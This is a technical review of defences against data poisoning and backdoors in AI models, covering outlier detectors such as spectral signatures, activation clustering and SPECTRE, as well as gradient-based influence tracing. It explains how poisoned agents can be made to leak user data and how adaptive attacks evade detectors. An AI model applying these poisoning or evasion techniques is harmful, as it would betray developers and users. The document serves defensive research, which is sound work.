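# Detecting poisoned AI models with and without access to the training data

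## How poisoning works and what a defender can see

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that an AI model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. The best-studied result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase, style or topic. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, dates the first attacks to 2017 and the first countermeasures to 2018. Most of the work since then has been on image classifiers, with text drawing more attention from 2022.

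Defences fall into two groups. A data-side defence inspects, scores or filters training examples, so it needs the training data. A model-only defence needs the trained model, either as a file or as a service that answers queries, but not its training data.

### Training, and where poison can enter

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, much of it text from the internet. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

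Fine-tuning further trains an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. This is often instruction data, which pairs requests with example answers to teach the model how to respond. For example, *Instella* (2025), which describes a small language model with fully public training data, reports 2.3 million such pairs.

Preference data usually comes last. Each item holds two answers to the same request, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. Some developers first train a separate scoring model on these judgements. Others train the language model directly on the pairs. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes this second method, called direct preference optimisation. Instella's developers used it with preference data that another project, OLMo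 2, had already published.

Attackers can target any of these stages. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists pretraining text, instruction data and human preference judgements as targets in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

### A harmless example, with the measurements

Suppose a company fine-tunes a cooking assistant on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, and a prankster has slipped in 50 of them. In each of the 50, the question mentions a copper kettle, and the answer is correct but ends with a sentence praising turnips. For example, one question asks how long to boil an egg in a copper kettle, and the answer gives the right time and adds that turnips are the best vegetable.

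Training makes each answer more likely given its question, and only the copper kettle predicts the turnip sentence in the data. The trained assistant therefore answers questions about bread and soup correctly. When a customer asks about descaling a copper kettle, a question that appears nowhere in the 50 pairs, the assistant gives sound advice and then praises turnips. The copper kettle is the trigger, and the praise of turnips is the target behaviour, meaning what the model does when the trigger is present.

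The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's intended behaviour. Testers normally measure it on prompts that contain the trigger. If they write 200 new questions about copper kettles and 184 of the answers end by praising turnips, the attack success rate is 92%. They also need to count how often the model praises turnips when the question doesn't mention the kettle, because a model that praises turnips whatever the question has an obvious fault rather than a backdoor.

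Suppose the company runs a detector over its 10,000 pairs. The detector flags 40 of the 50 poisoned pairs, a true positive rate of 80%, and 199 of the 9,950 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2%. Only about one in six flagged pairs is poisoned, because there are far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. This hardly matters to the company, which can discard all 239 flagged pairs and lose little clean data. But ten poisoned pairs remain, and the detection rates don't show whether ten are enough to plant the backdoor.

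The same two rates can also describe detectors that classify whole models as clean or backdoored, or that classify each input to a running model. A 2% false positive rate means discarding a few clean pairs when the detector classifies training pairs, but rejecting one clean model in fifty when it classifies models. Comparing rates across studies therefore requires care when the studies counted different items.

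### Poisoned datasets and tampered models

An attacker who poisons a shared dataset controls only some of the training examples. The developer who trains on them is acting in good faith and may be one of many. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents a training recipe whose 9.01 million instruction samples all come from 17 public datasets, with the records used as distributed. The developers screened the mix for overlap with the benchmarks they planned to report, not for poison, so poison in any of the 17 datasets could fairly easily have reached the model.

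In a tampering attack, the attacker trains or distributes the model. The attacker in *Plato's Form* (2026) is a training provider who fully controls the base model, the data and the training process. An attacker can also supply just one component. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) deals with adapters, small files of extra weights that users download and attach to a base model the attacker cannot modify.

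This distinction affects how much published data can help a defender. If a shared dataset is poisoned, other people can inspect the file that contains the poison. But someone who tampers with a model can keep the real training data private, or publish a clean dataset that the model wasn't trained on. An outsider would have trouble proving the mismatch without repeating the training. NIST recommends that dataset providers publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, so that downloaders can check that nobody has swapped its contents. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the provider released, but that file could have been poisoned before release.

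Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025) split the supply chain more finely, into three threat models. They fine-tuned AI agents, which are language models that act through web pages and software tools. The training data consisted of traces, which are records of what an agent observed and did at each step. The target behaviour was leaking the user's information to an outside server. They tested the agents on two benchmarks, τ-Bench for tool use and WebArena for web browsing.

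**Poisoned fine-tuning data.** The attacker supplies some of the traces used for fine-tuning. On τ-Bench, adding 100 poisoned samples to about 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97.13%. With 80 samples the rate was 1.02%, and with 40 it was zero. A filter that caught one in five of the 100 would therefore have stopped nearly all the attacks, but it would have made little difference if the attacker had planted 200. Boisvert and colleagues also screened the data with four guardrail models, which are built to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 7.8% of the poison on either benchmark. The one that reached 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench data, apparently because ordinary shop transactions contain many addresses and card numbers. These results are poor, but they apply only to guardrails, which look for content that reads as harmful. The test did not include methods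 that look for statistical signs of poison.

An attacker can release a base model that already contains a backdoor, which a developer then fine-tunes on clean data. In one experiment, the attack success rate was still above 90% on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena after fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean samples. The developer can't find the backdoor by inspecting the fine-tuning data, because that data is clean. The base models had learned from data that was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, so the experiment shows that a heavily trained backdoor persists. Fine-tuning might remove a weaker one more easily.

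**A poisoned collection environment.** Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent using websites and tools, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the traces. An attacker can plant instructions where the teacher will encounter them, without touching the dataset or the model. When the teacher follows those instructions, its actions become training data. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the student followed the planted instructions from 17% to 100% of τ-Bench tasks and from 41% to 91.65% of WebArena tasks. For a defender, the result is a poisoned dataset, but the poisoning is more visible because the traces contain the instructions. One guardrail model caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned WebArena samples with no false positives, but only 9.7% of the poisoned τ-Bench samples.

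### What a defender may hold

Papers define the usual terms for levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as sending queries and reading outputs, and white-box access as having the weights and everything one can compute from them. It puts the training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". Abad and colleagues count the training data as part of white-box access and call access to the weights without the data grey-box. A "white-box defence" may or may not need the dataset, depending on the paper, so it is safer to specify what the defender has.

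The developer has **the full training data**, and so does anyone else if the developer publishes it. A defender with this access can look for the poisoned examples themselves. Some defences compute each example's activations, the numbers a network produces internally for an input, and look for examples whose activations differ from the rest. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are the classic methods. Other defences start from bad behaviour that someone has already noticed and trace it back to the examples responsible. The defender can then delete the suspect examples and train a new model, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes. NIST cautions that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data, and less well against stealthy poison.

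**A small trusted dataset.** Many defenders lack the training data but have some clean examples of their own. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) is an early description of this set-up for image classifiers, and Abad and colleagues treat a clean set as a standard assumption. The trusted examples contain no poison, so defenders use them to learn what normal behavior looks like. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), for instance, the auditor picks a tolerable false positive rate α, computes a suspicion score for every trusted example, and sets the alarm threshold at the score that only a share α of them exceed. With 500 trusted cooking questions and α at 2%, about ten would set off the alarm. The auditor then checks the false positive rate on a second clean set.

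A defence calibrated on trusted examples works reliably only if those examples resemble the inputs the model will meet in use. Watch the Weights, for example, extracts the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags inputs whose activations align abnormally with those directions. When Boisvert and colleagues tested it, it caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of the clean tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. They attribute these false alarms to calibration data that differed from the tasks.

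A defender who downloads an open model's weights can read its activations, compute how small changes to an input would alter the output, and train the model further. This allows trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model show hidden behaviour. The defender can also search the weights directly for anomalies, or try to remove a backdoor without first identifying it. According to NIST, these methods generally assume a fixed trigger pattern, so a trigger that is a topic or a style is harder for them to handle.

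**The base model.** A defender who has both the suspect model and the model it started from can subtract one set of weights from the other to isolate what fine-tuning changed. An adapter needs no subtraction because it already contains only the change, and the defender can check the public base model by its hash. Some defenders also have a clean adapter for the same task as a reference. The comparison relies on a clean base model, because a backdoor that was there from the start may not show up in the difference.

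**Query access only.** A defender who can only query the model can run a behavioural audit, which searches for hidden behaviour by asking the model questions or setting it tasks and judging its responses. The defender can also screen inputs and outputs while the model is in use. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) includes even people who have downloaded a model in this group, on the assumption that they cannot do much with the weights. Casper and colleagues regard black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to queries, which they consider the minimum access any auditor should get, because an output that the auditor has seen is definitely the system's own, whereas other evidence is less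 conclusive. The two positions are compatible, since an output that shows the hidden behaviour is excellent evidence, but the auditor has to try an input containing the trigger to see it.

### How often the data is there to inspect

Most people who use an open model do not have its training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Those figures cover image and audio models as well as text. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 language model releases and found that none of the 27 that were only open-weight disclosed enough to replicate the pretraining data, while all 14 fully open ones did. The split is partly built in, since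 access to data helped decide which group a release belonged to, but it is still informative that none of the 27 disclosed enough.

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a finished model, after training. Another 33% intervene during training, when the defender has the data, and fewer than 5% work on the dataset before training begins.

The fair way to measure how much the training data improves detection is to compare having both the data and the model with having the model alone, since anyone with the dataset can usually get the model too, or train one. Ideally, two teams would examine the same poisoned model, one of them with its training set, and compare true positive rates at the same false positive rate. But Abad and colleagues found published set-ups so inconsistent that even defences of the same kind are hard to rank. Results can also depend heavily on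 the number of poisoned samples, as shown by the jump in attack success from 1% at 80 samples to 97% at 100.

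## Spectral signatures and activation clustering: finding outliers in the training set

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from November 2018, are the classic methods that use a model's activations to look for poisoned training data. In most of their original tests, which used small classifiers (networks that give each input one label from a short list), both methods removed nearly all the poison. Researchers have since found many attacks that evade both.

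### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied a simple kind of poison, such as pictures of planes that carry a small coloured mark and the wrong label, "bird". A network trained on these pictures learns to associate the mark with "bird". Its bird class then contains two groups, real birds and marked planes. The network needs the mark to predict the planes' assigned label, so training amplifies the mark's signal. The two groups should end up further apart in the network's activations than they were as pixels.

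The procedure has seven steps.

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset as it stands.
2. Run every training image through the network, record its representation $R(x)$ at one of the later layers, and group the representations by label.
3. Within each label, compute the mean representation $\bar{R}$ and subtract it from each one.
4. Stack the results into a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$, a vector of length one that points in the direction along which the class varies most.
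5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

6. Delete the images with the highest scores from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks likely.
7. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Step 6 requires the defender to guess how many images the attacker poisoned. It also deletes clean data, because the defender doesn't know which class contains the poison and has to trim all of them. With ten classes and a guess of 250, the defender deletes 3,750 images to remove 250 poisoned ones.

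The scores are useful only if $v$ points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which it does so closely enough. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images in a class, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of that class, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

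$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

When it holds, some cut-off along $v$ gives a true positive rate above $1-\varepsilon$ and a false positive rate below $\varepsilon$.

Mixing a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ into the class adds variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$ along the line between the two groups' means. If the poison is rare, this addition is small, and $v$ will point along some ordinary difference between birds instead. With 10% of the class poisoned, the means must be at least $\sqrt{60}\,\sigma$ apart, or about 7.7 standard deviations. With a hundredth as much poison, 0.1% of the class, they must be ten times further apart, at least $\sqrt{6000}\,\sigma$ or about 77 standard deviations.

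These distances are sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, so the method may well catch poison at smaller distances. (Their finite-sample version has a 10 in place of the 6, which gives 10 and 100 standard deviations.) The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is more informative than the constant.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tests the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Each run added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The paper calls these rates 5% and 10%, relative to the size of the class, but they are about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set. The tests used eight pairs of source and target classes and varied the shape, colour and position of the mark.

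In most runs the method removed all the poison or left only a few images. The worst reported result was for planes labelled as birds, where 57 of 250 poisoned images survived. These were too few to plant the backdoor. The retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of marked planes, down from 74.2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. With 500 poisoned images, only seven survived for the same pair of classes, as expected from the formula, because more poison gives a stronger signal.

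Two further checks support the explanation. The procedure failed on raw pixels, so the separation comes from training. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether greater variety among the clean images would hide the poison. The procedure still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs that targeted the merged class, although cats and dogs are similar enough that the class was still fairly uniform.

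### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from much the same intuition. The network may give a poisoned example and a clean one the same label for different reasons, and that difference should show in the activations. They divided each class into two groups instead of scoring examples along one direction.

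They too trained a network on the suspect data and recorded its last hidden layer's activations for every training example. Distances become less informative when points have many coordinates, so they first reduced the activations to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well. They then ran k-means with k set to 2. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

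K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the suspect group, then ask it to label that group. Clean examples should mostly get their old label back, while poisoned ones should mostly get the label of the class they came from. The group counts as poisoned if the most common other label outnumbers the old one.
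- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, whereas a class with 10% poison splits about 90 to 10. A defender who assumes a limit on the attacker's share can flag any group smaller than that.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer the points lie to their own group than to the other one. A high score suggests that the class really does consist of two groups, and the smaller one is then the suspect.

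Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on two image datasets and one text dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they poisoned 10% of every class, and clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. On LISA, a set of American road signs, they added a sticker to some stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". Clustering sorted every example correctly when 15% or 33% of the speed-limit class was poisoned. Those poisoning rates are high, but they could not get the backdoor to work at 10% or below.

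The text experiment used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Positive reviews with an invented signature at the end were labeled "negative" and accounted for about 10% of the negative class. The method again found them all, splitting the class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The common words in the smaller group included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews, so a person could have confirmed the finding quickly. This was an easy case because every poisoned review contained the same unusual string, which a simple word count might have found.

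Reclassification was the most reliable of the three tests. It gave the correct result in every case Chen and colleagues report, though it requires more training. In one run, they poisoned the class of warning signs with both stop signs and speed limit signs, and the other two tests failed. The class's silhouette score was 0.09, the same as without poison, and its 29 to 71 split resembled the 30 to 70 split of some clean digit classes.

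*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies both methods to medical images. It deals with the same problem by flagging the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the class. A clean class that happened to split 30 to 70 would still lose nearly a third of its images under that rule, so a stricter output flags an image in that group only if its spectral score is also in the top tenth of its class.

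### SPECTRE: allowing for ordinary variation

Spectral signatures fail when examples vary more along some unrelated direction than along the one that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose the clean pictures in a class have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, perhaps brightness, and of 1 along another. One picture in forty is poisoned and sits 6 units away along the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 1.9, but the variance in brightness is 100. The top singular vector therefore points along the brightness direction, and the defender deletes unusually bright or dark pictures.

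*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) fixed this by rescaling the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. In the example, both directions would then have a clean variance of 1, and the 1.9 would stand out. Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean data, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. If the defender computes the covariance from the mixture, the poison inflates the variance in its own direction, and the rescaling then shrinks the signal it should reveal. *SPECTRE* therefore used a robust estimator, designed to limit how far a small fraction of bad points can shift the estimate.

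The final score also differs. If $\tilde{h}_i$ is the whitened representation of example $i$ and $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^\top Q\, \tilde{h}_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\|\tilde{\Sigma}\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this measures an example's overall distance from the centre, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4 so that several strong directions count, which helps when the poisoned examples don't all lie along one line.

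In a CIFAR-10 test with trucks labelled as deer, the training set contained 250 poisoned images. The method removed 131 of them without whitening, 203 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 249 after whitening with the robust covariance. With 125 poisoned images the counts were 0, 51 and 124, so every removal depended on whitening, and more than half also depended on the robust estimate.

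In this test, the original spectral method reduced the attack success rate after retraining to 0.4% with 500 poisoned images. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%, and with 125 it rose from 62.7% to 83.4% because the defence had deleted clean deer images and kept the poisoned ones. SPECTRE reduced the rate to 0.1% or less in all three cases. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with 250 poisoned images on the same dataset, so the original method must be sensitive to details such as the trigger and the choice of classes.

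Hayase and colleagues also compared SPECTRE with activation clustering, but their comparison may understate how well clustering works. They deleted a fixed number of random examples from the suspect group, whereas Chen and colleagues would have removed or relabelled the whole group.

With SPECTRE, the defender still has to guess the amount of poison. The guarantee for its robust estimator assumes that clean data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and it requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The activations here had 4,096 dimensions, which would require roughly 17 million images even before accounting for the poison rate, but each class had only 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore kept only the directions in which the activations varied most. They used a rule to choose how many to keep, because no fixed number worked across all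 their tests.

### When poison does not stand apart

All three methods rely on the latent-separability assumption, which is that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an early sign that this assumption could fail, from a test of spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Although the testers told the detector which class to examine and let it flag 135 images, it flagged no poisoned images for most pairs of classes.

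Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 images, about 0.3% of the training set, using six attacks from the literature and two of their own, designed to make the network's activations for poisoned images resemble those for clean ones. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

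| Detector | Six existing attacks | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

Against the existing attacks, SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisoned examples and only 0.2% of the clean data. Activation clustering removed all the poisoned examples in one case, none in two, and about a third in the other three. Each one-third figure could be the average of three runs, one that removed all the poisoned examples and two that removed none, and the attack success rates after retraining are consistent with this. If so, whether a single run worked in those cases depended on chance.

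The share of poison removed also does not reliably indicate whether the backdoor is gone. Spectral signatures removed 63.5% of the poison in one attack and 62.9% in another. After retraining, the first attack succeeded 1.1% of the time and the second 96.4%.

The two adaptive attacks beat every detector. After SPECTRE and retraining, their success rates were 69.0% and 94.8%, close to the 76.5% and 97.5% they had with no defence. But Qi and colleagues found that the attacks became much easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. Also, when they gave a simple classifier labels showing which images were poisoned, it could still find a difference between the two groups. Some trace of the poison therefore remained, but it was too faint for a detector that has to work without such labels. They left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove the trace completely.

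### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature, such as pointed ears, since both are properties an input may have.

They give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels alone. A network trained on the result tended to classify anything with a hat as a cat. This is a backdoor by any ordinary definition, yet each altered training example is a correctly labelled cat in a hat, and a collection of real photographs could contain plenty of those. In the second, they didn't change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made the network label it "tennis ball" because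 of what that class normally looks like. An attacker could use this like a planted trigger, even though the dataset contains no poison.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) had already reported how activation clustering handles natural triggers of this kind, which work on ordinary models. It gives the method's silhouette scores for sets of clean images, with and without images carrying these triggers. The two groups of scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the ones with triggers.

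Every detector therefore assumes something, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which is harder to violate without weakening the attack. Let $g(k)$ be the average performance, on examples with a given feature, of models retrained on data in which exactly $k$ examples have that feature. The feature's strength is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the gain from one more such example. A few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve accuracy on that breed, while another picture containing grass changes little. A backdoor that works with little poison must have high strength at some value of $k$. A natural feature that was even stronger would make a better trigger than the planted one.

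To estimate a feature's strength without knowing the feature in advance, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment on random portions of CIFAR-10, then removed the examples that seemed to carry the strongest feature. In all eight test settings, the retrained network classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, almost the same as for clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. But few defenders could train 100,000 versions of a large model, and the procedure deletes a fixed share of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned.

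Their comparison with the older detectors makes those detectors harder to rank. In one setting with mislabelled images and a 1.5% poison rate, a network with no defence classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly, compared with 19.7% after activation clustering, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 31.0% after spectral signatures. Spectral signatures did better than SPECTRE in all six settings where they ran both, the reverse of what Hayase and colleagues and Qi and colleagues found. The network, the triggers and the amount of poison all differed between the studies, so it's hard to tell which caused the reversal.

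The argument about features holds for detectors that know nothing except the data, but a person often knows more. Someone reviewing a suspicious group can call it poison with confidence if it consists of stop signs labelled "speed limit", and can at least ask where the pictures came from if it consists of cats in hats. The outlier methods are therefore more useful for choosing which examples a person should look at than for deleting examples automatically, although this helps only when the poison is in the group the methods pick out.

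### From labelled classes to free text

Most of these experiments used classifiers, and the methods depend on the class labels. Grouping examples by label concentrates the poison, so the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 were about 1% of the training set but close to 10% of one class. Tran and colleagues' condition requires a gap of 24 standard deviations for a 1% share, but 7.7 for a 10% share. Grouping by label also keeps the clean examples in each group fairly similar, which reduces $\sigma$.

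A language model's instruction data has no such groups. In the cooking assistant's 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, the 50 that praise turnips make up 0.5%, so the condition requires a gap of about 35 standard deviations. The clean pairs range from egg timings to descaling advice, and the direction of greatest variation would probably separate recipes from questions about equipment. A defender could sort the pairs by topic first, but the sorting might not put the poisoned pairs together. Reclassification is also harder to apply, since a removed answer has no "true class" that a new model could assign to it.

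It is also not obvious which representation to use. A classifier's last hidden layer summarises the whole input just before the decision, whereas a model that writes text produces activations at every layer for every token. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), which extends spectral signatures to models that output sequences, proposes two ways of extracting a single representation from inside the network. Simple word counts and the network's input embeddings did not work at all. As Improta (2025) explains in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, the 2020 study also examined several leading singular vectors, not just the top one, because poison in code may show up in more than one direction. Not all work on code has this difficulty, since the procedure in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still goes through the training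 set label by label, as the 2018 method did.

Improta tested both 2018 methods on three models that write Python code from a description. The poisoned examples replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job. With 20% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures caught at best a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples it flagged were clean. With 5% poisoned, it caught 28%, and about six in seven of the examples it flagged were clean. Activation clustering was less stable, and one version flagged 61% of the examples in a dataset with no poison.

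Free-form output only partly explains these results. The attack also had no trigger, so training had no special signal to amplify, and the methods might do better against a true backdoor in the same models. The best results came from a program that scans code for known security flaws and never looks at a model's activations. At 5% poison, it caught 35 of 60 poisoned examples, with 80 false alarms. It was designed to recognise bad code, an advantage a defender would not have when searching for an unknown target behaviour.

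The evidence is more limited for general instruction data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that their attack survived all three detectors, but they ran the detectors on embeddings from a separate sentence model rather than on the trained model's own activations. Filters that use gradients, which indicate how each example would change the model, can work without classes.

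## Influence and gradient methods: tracing bad behaviour to training examples

Influence methods, unlike outlier detectors, start from something the model did, such as praising turnips in an answer about kettles, and estimate which training examples made it more likely. They need both the training data and the model, and usually someone must have already seen the bad behaviour.

### What an influence function estimates

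An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less in training. To measure this exactly, a defender would have to retrain the model once per example. The estimate needs only the finished model. As Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it, the influence of a training example $z$ on a behaviour $f$ is

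$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, H_\theta^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $f(\theta)$ is a number that measures the behaviour, often the log-probability of a bad answer. The training loss $L(z,\theta)$ is high when the model predicts the training example $z$ badly. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases. The Hessian $H_\theta$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight in the training loss should increase $f$.

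Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its estimate of how many minutes to boil an egg, and four training examples with the answers 6, 7, 8 and 19. If the loss is half the squared error, training settles on the average, so $\theta = 10$. Let $f$ be the estimate, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1. The 19-minute example has a loss gradient of $10 - 19 = -9$, so its influence is $+9$. Deleting one of four examples removes a quarter of the total weight, so the formula predicts a fall of $9/4 = 2.25$ minutes, to 7.75. Retraining on the other three examples gives 7, a fall of 3 minutes. The formula underestimates the fall because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's weight to its complete deletion.

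The Hessian matters once there is more than one weight. Suppose the loss has curvature 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and $f$ rises equally fast with both. Example A has a loss gradient of $(-2, 0)$ and example B has $(0, -1)$. Comparing gradients alone gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature gives A 0.5 and B 1, so B ranks first. A's score drops because moving the first weight sharply raises the loss on the rest of the data, which limits how far A can shift it.

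A model with seven billion weights would have a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to store. Luo and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from much smaller matrices. TracIn, an older method that needs less computation, ignores curvature and compares only gradients. LESS compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers, then compares the gradients' directions and ignores their size. Ignoring size helps because short answers tend to have larger gradients, so a method that takes size into account can favour examples for being short.

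### From a bad answer to a cleaned dataset

Suppose a customer tells the cooking company that its assistant praised turnips in an answer about a copper kettle. The company takes that question and answer as its target and scores all 10,000 training pairs by their influence on the turnip sentence. It doesn't know that 50 pairs are poisoned, so it deletes perhaps the 100 highest-scoring ones. It then fine-tunes the base model again on the rest and asks it new questions about copper kettles.

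The company should also train a model with 100 random pairs deleted, because any retraining can change a model's behaviour a little. Many studies skip the retraining and report only precision, the share of top-ranked examples that were poisoned.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report such a ranking test for backdoors. They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3) on 5,000 instruction examples, 250 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples trained the models to include an insult in the answer when the prompt began with a short trigger. The attack success rate was above 99% on all three models.

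The RepT method uses gradients with respect to the model's activations rather than its weights. It describes each example by two lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which should summarise the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activations would need to change to make that answer more likely. RepT then ranks the training examples by how closely their combined lists match those of the observed bad answer.

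Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned, depending on the model. None of the six other methods exceeded 8%, compared with the 5% expected from random selection. These methods, which included TracIn, LESS and ordinary influence functions, worked better when the planted examples were openly harmful requests. In that test, LESS reached 90% to 98% precision in its top ten, but only 24% to 29% in its top 250.

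RepT was also fast. On a single H100, a high-end AI chip, it took 22 minutes for Llama 2 7B with an adapter, compared with 20 hours for ordinary influence functions. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, RepT took 26 minutes, compared with 140 hours for LESS.

This test was easy, though, because anyone who had seen one triggered prompt could search the dataset for its prefix and find all 250 examples in seconds. Li and colleagues did not include a text search among their baselines. RepT's advantage would be clearer if the trigger were a topic or a style. RepT also found planted factual errors, which had no trigger, with 88% to 98% precision when 100 of 1,000 examples were wrong, but those examples all contained the same wrong word. Li and colleagues did not delete the flagged examples and retrain the model.

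### Scoring nearly a million examples

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scaled gradient comparison up to a full post-training dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, ignores curvature, computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, and stores 64 numbers per layer. It processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, in about an hour on eight H100s.

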